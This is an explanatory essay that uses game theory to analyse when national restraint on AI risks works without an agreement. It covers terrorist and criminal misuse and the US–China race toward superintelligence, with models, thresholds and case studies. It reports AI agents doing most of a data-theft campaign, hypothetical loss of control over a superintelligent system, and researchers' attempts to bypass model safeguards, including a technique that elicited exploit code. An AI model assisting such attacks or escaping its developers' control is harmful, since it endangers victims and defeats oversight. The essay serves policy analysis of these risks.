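# Shared AI threats: where national restraint enforces itself and where binding agreements are needed

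## Two threats, three simple games and what "binding" means

Some dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threaten rival countries alike. Criminals can use AI models to break into computer networks, terrorists might use them to make biological weapons, and a very capable system might act against its developers' intentions in ways that nobody can correct or stop. Governments can lower these risks through restraint, meaning any precaution with AI that takes money and time, from safeguards on a released model to a halt in developing stronger ones. But the United States and China, the two governments with the most power to exercise restraint, are competing over the same technology. Much therefore depends on whether a country that takes a precaution alone is better off for it.

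National restraint probably enforces itself for some precautions. For others, a country that holds back while its rival presses on may end up worse off than if neither had held back. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can distinguish these situations.

### The two threats

Non-state misuse is the use of AI by terrorists, criminals or lone individuals to cause serious harm. Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a recent case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a hacking collective that extorts companies by threatening to publish stolen data, broke into a firm that supplies software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate cloud environments in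 about 34 hours. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) explains that such tokens can let a thief enter a cloud service as a legitimate user without knowing the password. AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions by themselves, did nearly all of the work. The people involved set broad goals and told Claude to try something else when an approach failed.

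The attackers used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, not its strongest models. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for publication, so they are poor evidence of how common such attacks are, but they suggest that a small group can now do what recently took many skilled people. AI could also enable attacks far worse than data theft. Kyle Chan is particularly concerned about biological weapons, because AI tools could guide untrained people through obtaining materials and making a pathogen. His essay appears in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue.

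The other threat comes from racing, which means that a country develops AI faster than it would if it did not fear being overtaken by a rival. Suppose that the United States and China each believe that whoever first builds an AI system far more capable than any human will dominate the other. Each plans to test every new system for dangerous abilities, release it in stages, and hold it back if its behavior is hard to explain. These precautions each take weeks or months. Because each government suspects the other of skipping some, it skips some itself. One of them finishes first with a system that nobody has checked properly, and its developers find that they cannot correct it or switch it off. This is called loss of control, and it would harm both countries.

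The story is hypothetical, but parts of it have a basis in current politics. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a program to reach human-level AI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. They argue that such a race would risk defeat by the rival and war, as earlier arms races did, and would add a new danger, losing control to the machines. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which would make the two-sided race still partly a forecast.

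The two threats differ in how much a precaution sets a country back against its rivals. When a US company blocks hackers from its models, it gives up some revenue and convenience, but the United States hardly falls behind China. When a country delays a new system for six months of testing, it may lose the lead.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A simple game has two players, here countries A and B. Each chooses whether to exercise restraint, without knowing what the other will choose, so there are four possible results. A payoff is a number that ranks a result for one country, by that country's own standards, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The ranks do not show how much better one result is than another.

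A country's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other country does. A dominant choice is the best reply to everything the other country might do, so a country that has one does not need to guess its rival's plans or trust its rival. In an equilibrium, each country's choice is a best reply to the other's (Slantchev 2014, *National Security Strategy*), so neither gains by changing its own choice alone.

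A game can have more than one equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If both go to the first friend's favorite, neither wants to leave, and the same is true at the other shop. An equilibrium also doesn't have to be good for the players. In one of the games below, the only equilibrium is an outcome that both players would give something up to escape.

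### Three games

In each table the number before the comma is A's payoff and the number after it is B's. Bold type marks an equilibrium.

In a **harmony game**, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Safeguards against criminal misuse would be an example if each country lost more from attacks using its own unguarded models than it would spend on guarding them.

| | B adopts safeguards | B does without |
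|---|---|---|
| A adopts safeguards | **4, 4** | 2, 3 |
| A does without | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts safeguards, A gets 4 with safeguards and 3 without. If B doesn't, A gets 2 with safeguards and 1 without. Safeguards are therefore the dominant strategy for A, and the same reasoning applies to B. If B went without safeguards, A's payoff would fall from 4 to 2, but A would still have no reason to drop its own.

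In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |

A now does best, with a payoff of 4, if it races while B holds back, and worst, with 1, if it holds back while B races. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. A promise from B to hold back would not help, even if A fully believed it, because A would still gain by racing. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare apply the same numbers to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both kept building weapons and ended up poorer and less secure.

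People in the AI industry often describe their own position this way. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In the same week, leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). They are describing the same kind of problem, though between companies rather than countries.

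The third game is the **stag hunt**, sometimes called a trust dilemma. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each side does best to restrain itself if the other does, and to race if the other doesn't.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
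| A races | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

Winning is worth less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. A country that races against a restrained rival gets 3 instead of 4, perhaps because it still risks losing control of whatever it builds. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

Calculating how confident A must be requires treating the payoffs as amounts, not just ranks. Let *p* be the probability that B restrains itself.

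- Restraint gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.
- Racing gives A an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Restraint does at least as well as racing when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least one half. At 50% both choices average 2.5, and below that A should race, even though it would prefer that nobody did. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If holding back alone were a disaster worth −4 instead of 1, A would need to be about 86% sure that B would hold back for restraint to do as well as racing. The other two games have no such threshold. With the payoffs in their tables, at every value of *p*, racing beats restraint by 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and having safeguards beats going without them by 1 in the harmony game.

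The three games differ in whether a country prefers to hold back or race when its rival holds back, and which it prefers when its rival races. Exchanging the 4 and the 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, so that a country would rather join a restrained rival than beat it, gives the stag hunt. Exchanging the 2 and the 1 as well, so that a country would rather hold back alone than race alongside its rival, gives the harmony game. Roussel and colleagues build their model of a US–China race on the same two comparisons. In their model, a country prefers restraint in both situations once losing control would be bad enough relative to the prize for winning. The two countries' preferences can also differ. In one case in the model, the country in front prefers to pause, while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it and races.

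### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

Restraint that needs no outside authority to uphold it goes by the name "self-enforcing", but the word covers two quite different situations.

Restraint is self-enforcing in the simplest sense when it serves a country's own interest whatever its rival does, as safeguards do in the harmony game. It requires no inspections, and a breach by one country gives the other no reason to follow.

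Game theorists also call an *agreement* self-enforcing when each side keeps it because the other's response would leave a cheater worse off. Without that response, either side might cheat. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each will restrain itself until the other races, then race forever. A country that keeps to this gets 3 a year. A country that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, so it gains 1 once and then loses 1 a year. Cheating leaves a country better off only if it values a payoff next year at less than half of the same payoff this year.

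Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version. Two AI companies each choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading company's capabilities run ahead of safety, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat that both will race later can give each company a reason to keep to a safer pace now. In their model, this threat is weaker if a company can hide new capabilities for some time before deploying them, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. They think their results might carry over to competition between the United States and China, though they wrote the model for firms that maximize profits.

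The same logic limits what "binding" can mean between countries. A contract binds two companies because a court can order the one that breaks it to pay, and the state will enforce the order. No world government can do the same for the United States and China. A binding agreement between them can contain stated obligations, checks on compliance (verification) and consequences for a breach, but the two countries have to carry out the checks and impose the consequences themselves, or support an organization that does. Signing the agreement does not make restraint in a country's interest regardless of what its rival does, so the agreement holds only as long as each country expects the other to discover a breach and respond in a way that leaves the cheater worse off.

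### The ladder of commitment

Several degrees of commitment lie between doing nothing and signing a treaty. The least demanding is **parallel national rules**, which are precautions that each country adopts without making them conditional on another country's. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the risks because it considers that essential to its own security, "regardless of what the other does." The two governments can still talk, for example to compare methods of testing for dangerous abilities, as long as neither treats its own safety measures as concessions to bargain with.

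*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) offers a precedent from 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy, which each favored for its own reasons.

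**Reciprocal restraint** is more demanding because each country holds back only while it sees the other doing the same. Without a treaty, either can abandon restraint at any time. This could be enough in a stag hunt, where both sides want mutual restraint and lack only confidence in each other. Sheehan warns that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and guardrails will assume that it has sacrificed safety for speed, a belief that makes racing the best reply.

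A **binding agreement** is at the top of the ladder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous lines of research and the scale of AI training (the computing process that produces a model). Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties do not trust each other.

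Matching the threats to this ladder suggests that protection against non-state misuse needs only parallel national rules, while an end to racing needs a binding agreement. This is because safeguards against criminals benefit the country that adopts them, as in the harmony game, whereas a country that slows down alone risks the worst result in either of the other two games.

Either half of the claim could be wrong. Chan points out that criminals can practise "safety arbitrage" by choosing the country whose AI systems have the fewest restrictions. Each country might therefore have good reason to guard its own models yet remain exposed through its rival's. Preventing a race, meanwhile, may not always require a treaty. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies respond only to current capabilities and the current state of safety. They race when the risk of disaster is low, and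 may either race or keep a safe pace when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies hold back without being forced to by a government. Sheehan would begin with parallel rules and regards binding agreements as a bonus, but he concedes that his approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

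## A test for when restraint pays without an agreement

Whether a country can take a precaution without waiting for its rival depends on two things: whether it would hold back if its rival did not, and whether it would hold back if its rival did. Each pair of answers corresponds to a different game.

| Would it hold back if the rival raced? | Would it hold back if the rival held back? | Game |
|---|---|---|
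| Yes | Yes | Harmony game |
| No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| No | No | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Yes | No | Chicken |

In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) says that each driver most wants to stay on course while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. Two countries would be in this position if each wanted to race against a cautious rival but thought that two reckless AI programs at once would be too dangerous. Each would then try to make the other hold back.

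Two "no" answers indicate a prisoner's dilemma only if both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If at least one prefers mutual racing, the situation is what Oye calls deadlock, and no agreement on restraint can benefit both. A government might prefer mutual racing if it expected fast AI development to bring large benefits and little danger.

Oye's test is slightly different. He asks whether a country would rather cheat alone than cooperate alone. But those two outcomes differ in both countries' choices, and a country controls only its own. In a harmony game over safeguards, a country might well rather its rival adopt them alone than do so itself, and still do best by adopting them.

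In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) reserves "cooperation" for governments that adjust their policies because those policies conflict or might conflict. He uses "harmony" for cases where each government helps the others by pursuing its own interest, so nobody has to negotiate or even communicate. Two countries with similar AI safeguards may therefore not be cooperating. Oye recommends checking for harmony before trying to explain how states overcame the temptation to cheat.

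### A model of the race to superintelligence

The model by Roussel and colleagues puts numbers on both questions. Two countries each choose once, either to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The better choice depends on four quantities:

- The **capability gap** (Δ) is the leader's head start in computing power, research and economic resources. It is zero when the countries are evenly matched.
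- The **winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0 to 1. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, so with W at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The **cost of uncontrolled AI** (C) falls on both countries, whichever of them built the system.
- **Uncertainty** (σ) measures how much the result depends on luck and how little on the capability gap.

Total defeat is worth 0 and loss of control is worth −C, so C = 0 means that loss of control is as bad as total defeat, not that it is harmless. At C = 1, loss of control is as far below total defeat as victory is above it. Some models leave out the difference between defeat and loss of control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, treats defeat by a rival and a catastrophe as equally bad. It lists this among its model's main limitations, since states would probably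 prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI.

Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner's system escapes control, or a safety level (s) of 0.85. Pausing removes that risk, raising s to 1. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, and an older survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These results are compatible with 15%, but also with quite different figures.

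The chance of winning follows a logistic curve. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

which is one half at parity and approaches 1 as the gap grows. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times. Between evenly matched countries, the one that races then wins 82% of the time and the one that pauses wins 18%.

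A country's expected payoff is the sum of two parts:

- its chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C], with its own safety level as s
- its chance of losing × [s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C], with its rival's safety level as s

Only the winner's precautions affect the danger, because the model ends as soon as one country succeeds. For evenly matched countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these payoffs:

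| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a country does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 versus 0.50) or races (0.28 versus 0.06), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 5, the country does better by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races, which makes the game a stag hunt. When C is 10, pausing alone is slightly better than joining the race, and the game is a harmony game.

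A country switches between pausing and racing at the values of C where the two choices have equal payoffs. In both formulas, P is the country's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice.

- Above the **cooperation threshold**, it pauses if its rival pauses: C = [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
- Above the **unilateral threshold**, it pauses even if its rival races: C = [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

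For the countries in the table, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, racing dominates, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.59 and 8.86 the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust, and above 8.86 it is a harmony game, which they call Safe Harmony.

The exact thresholds mean little, since nobody has measured C for any government, but it is useful to see what changes them. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, they drop to 0.81 and 5.91, because there is less to gain by winning. If σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing improves a country's odds by less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two countries always wins, so a higher σ only makes the result depend more on chance.

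### A precaution that barely affects the race

Roussel and colleagues consider only superintelligence, but their formulas can also illustrate a precaution that has little bearing on who wins. If W is only 0.1, a safe defeat is worth 0.9, almost as much as a victory, and the thresholds at parity fall to −0.74 and −0.01. Both are below zero, so a country does best to take the precaution at any C of zero or more, whatever its rival does. But the second threshold is only just below zero, and with W at 0.2 a country would no longer take the precaution alone unless C were about 1.

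A different version of this example may better fit safeguards on a released model. The contest between the United States and China could be just as fierce, with W at 1, while going without safeguards gains a country hardly any speed. If the speed gain B falls to a tenth of its original size and the risk remains 15%, both thresholds come to about −0.54, so a country again does better by taking the precaution, even without an agreement.

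These results assume that the harm, if it occurs, is at least as bad as total defeat. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen might be that bad, but most cybercrime is far less serious. For smaller harms, whether restraint is worthwhile without an agreement depends much more on how much a country gives up by adopting the safeguard.

### When one country is ahead

The two countries can also give different answers. With a capability gap of 0.2, and W back at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. The thresholds then separate:

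| | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Either country at parity | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Follower | 3.56 | 16.38 |

The leader has little to gain from racing because it will probably win anyway. Even if it pauses alone, it has a 62% chance of winning. The follower is much more tempted to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

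For values of C between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The leader's restraint makes sense because it lowers the risk of losing control from 15%, if both countries raced, to about 6%, since the follower wins only 38% of the time.

Below 1.35 both countries race, for different reasons. The leader would pause if the follower did, but it knows the follower won't. Preemption is therefore a wider category than the prisoner's dilemma, since it includes cases where only one side would race whatever the other did.

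When C is above 3.56, the follower is willing to pause if the leader does, and the leader pauses regardless. A mutual pause is then the only equilibrium. For evenly matched countries, this is guaranteed only once C reaches 8.86. In this model, a clear lead makes mutual restraint easier to reach if losing control would be harmful enough. Otherwise, the lead leaves a cautious country open to being overtaken.

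In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, and people were more likely to choose it right after their opponent did. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

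The first of these results fits the idea of a follower that races while the leader relaxes. It is tentative, because the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the analysis's two fullest versions. The lack of response to higher risk is harder to reconcile with a model in which countries change course once the danger passes a threshold. But any setback in the experiment hit only the participant who had taken the risk, so the result provides little evidence about a disaster that both sides would share.

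### Where the model is weakest

In the model, a country that "pauses" is still competing, only more slowly and with perfect safety, and it can still build superintelligence first. If pausing instead meant leaving the race, a country that paused alone would be certain to lose, and the risk of losing control would be 15% whether one country raced or both did. Pausing alone would then give up any chance of victory without making anyone safer. Racing would be the better reply to a racing rival however large C was, and Safe Harmony between evenly matched countries would disappear.

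This seems to me the most serious objection to using the model as an argument for a one-sided moratorium.

A country's withdrawal would lower the danger only if its presence had made its rival more reckless or if a second program added a second chance of disaster. The model includes neither effect.

The model also assumes that a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. Doubling the risk from racing to 30% lowers the cooperation threshold at parity to 0.58, but the added speed raises the unilateral threshold to 21.3. If the speed gain stayed the same, the thresholds would be 0.29 and 3.06. The assumed risk matters just as much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI companies with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and again with 25%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,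 and treats it as the upper end of a range. With a 75% risk and the original speed gain, both of Roussel and colleagues' thresholds would be below zero, so even evenly matched rivals would pause unilaterally.

Real countries can also respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which the leader waits, the follower races until it catches up, and both then keep to a safe pace. What looks like Subversion in a single round may thus be a step toward mutual restraint, provided the follower eventually slows down. In one of their examples, if the rival never slows down, a leader that slows down earns slightly less than it would by racing from the start.

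It can also help if each side can see the other stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each see immediately when the other stops for good. Once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other does. Neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries have to choose without seeing what the others do.

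Another simplification is that both countries put the same value on C. If one of two evenly matched governments puts it at 10 and the other at 1, the first always pauses and the second always races, so the result resembles Subversion even though neither is ahead. Such disagreement is likely. Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible actors to differ about what is safe, and think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

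Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, American opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. But a government gives up far less by setting up an institute than by pausing, so the institutes are weak evidence that governments would accept a pause. Their claim is also conditional. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they write that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

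Finally, governments are not single actors. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US administration also has to think about the next election, which can favor short-term policies over the country's long-term interest. Keohane describes a similar problem in trade, where a government may restrict imports to protect the industries that would lose from them, even if the country as a whole would benefit. AI companies pay for safeguards that also benefit others, and they have a reason to present any safeguard as a competitive handicap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how US officials and AI companies invoke competition with China to oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." A country in a harmony game over some precaution could therefore still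 fail to take it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), sorts technological dangers by who would cause the harm and why. He is concerned only with devastation on a huge scale, such as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, and distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1:** a technology makes mass destruction so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it.
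- **Type-2a:** powerful actors, usually states, have both the ability and an incentive to cause it.
- **Type-2b:** a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who use it cause a disaster by accident.

Bostrom illustrates Type-1 by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Out of millions of people, a few would use it, and the threat of punishment would not stop them all. Each state would therefore need to catch attackers before they acted, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. A state's control over its own population does not help against Type-2a, because the state itself has the incentive to do harm. Type-2a requires global governance, by which he means a reliable way to make states cooperate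 even when their vital security interests are at stake.

One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles an AI race. During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists briefly worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and another ten years of study could have settled the question. The scientists would have wanted to wait but feared that Germany would not. Bostrom counts this as Type-2a, since nobody wants the disaster but rivalry gives each side a reason to risk it.

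His typology supports distinguishing misuse, which countries can police at home, from racing, which they have to restrain together. But it does not separate the stag hunt, where reciprocal restraint may be enough, from the prisoner's dilemma, since both could count as Type-2a. And if C were above both countries' unilateral thresholds, they would have no incentive to race, so the danger would not be Type-2a.

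Type-0 shows that an agreement can fail for reasons other than cheating. If two governments greatly underestimate the danger of a new AI system, they may coordinate perfectly and agree to build it.

Policing and global governance also overlap, and Bostrom concludes that some dangers from individuals require both. He gives the case of a pathogen that one person could release and that would kill billions. If a single state refused to police its own population, perhaps because it valued privacy more, every other state would remain exposed.

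## Why each country guards against terrorist and criminal misuse by itself

Three points support the argument that a country has reason to guard its AI models against criminals and terrorists even without a promise from its rival. First, attackers can turn a model against the country whose companies built it. Second, safeguards prevent part of that damage whatever other countries do. Third, refusing dangerous requests hardly slows a country's AI development.

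Let *L* be the damage a country expects at home from attacks that use its own models unguarded, *f* the fraction of it that safeguards would prevent, and *k* what the safeguards cost, including any ground lost to a rival. The country is better off with safeguards when

*fL* > *k*.

If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker may turn to another, so *f* excludes attacks that would go ahead with other tools. If a rival's models are almost as capable and have no safeguards, *f* is small.

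Specialists in both countries accept the general argument. In the Brookings collection, Chan describes preventing such attacks as a national interest shared by the United States and China, and Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, writes that it is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals." Neither estimates the three quantities.

### How much AI helps attackers

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several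 flaws in Linux to go from ordinary user access to full control of a machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

Weaker models also help attackers, as the ShinyHunters thefts showed, and so do open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how far open-weight models get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32%, ahead of the leading open-weight model of June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

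Test scores do not measure how many crimes will occur, because an attacker also has to choose a target, avoid detection and profit from the result. Nobody has a good figure for *L* either. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, but that figure covers crimes committed without AI and does not show how much of the damage falls on any one country. Still, there is no longer any doubt that a thief can use an American model against an American hospital as easily as against a foreign one.

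The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished results from Dyno Therapeutics. Although Anthropic had not trained them for this, they did better than AI systems built to analyze proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

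But shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this kind of work, and predicting it is far from building a weapon. The test did not measure whether an untrained person could obtain the materials and grow a pathogen, which is Chan's main worry. Qi adds that AI design tools are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak. The case for precaution in biology therefore rests mostly on how bad an attack would be. If an attack would cost a country $1 trillion, even a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of one means an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

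### Claude Mythos and Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. No law or foreign promise required this. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers had similar tools. The project gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain such software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join.

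Repairing software is the clearest case of a precaution that works whatever a rival does. Once a company has fixed a flaw, an attacker cannot exploit it with an American model, a Chinese one or no model at all. But flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the slow part is now checking them, reporting them and writing the repairs.

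Anthropic released a guarded version of the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities and for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests where the classifiers blocked such requests instead, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody tried to get around the classifiers. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak," a trick that would unlock many dangerous abilities, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short trial.

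These safeguards had drawbacks. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on them in the month before the launch. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, which customers disliked. Most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones from scientists, went to the weaker model. But the classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, and they did not make the underlying model less capable. Approved security organizations could use the same model without the hacking restrictions, under the name Mythos 5, and Anthropic's own scientists used it to design proteins.

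This supports the third step of the argument, at least for safeguards of this kind, which limit who can use an ability without taking it away from the country that built the model. The staff who worked on classifiers might otherwise have built better models, but that loss is much smaller than the loss from pausing development.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's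 Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

In the terms used above, *f* was close to zero for this behavior, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both.

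The episode shows that a US government was willing to impose a large cost on an American company without asking China for anything. It is weaker evidence that the government was acting against criminals, because the order applied to foreigners. An American criminal could have kept using the models if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that if every company had to recall models over such narrow weaknesses, new releases would essentially stop.

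### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had a harder problem, because a company that publishes a model's weights (the parameters that determine how it behaves) cannot make every user go through its classifiers. But it can change what the model learns. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported that it had removed hacking-related material from the training.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains how this worked. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software as training went on, and traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short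 hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on this test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

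The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and a model that solves four-fifths of such tasks would still be very useful to a criminal. It may matter more that the cuts left Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly behind DeepSeek's open model at this kind of work, because without them it would have given attackers a better one.

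That fits Moonshot's stated reason. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organizations check old, neglected software. Its standard depends on what others build, though not on a promise from anyone. Each time another company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open model without breaking its rule.

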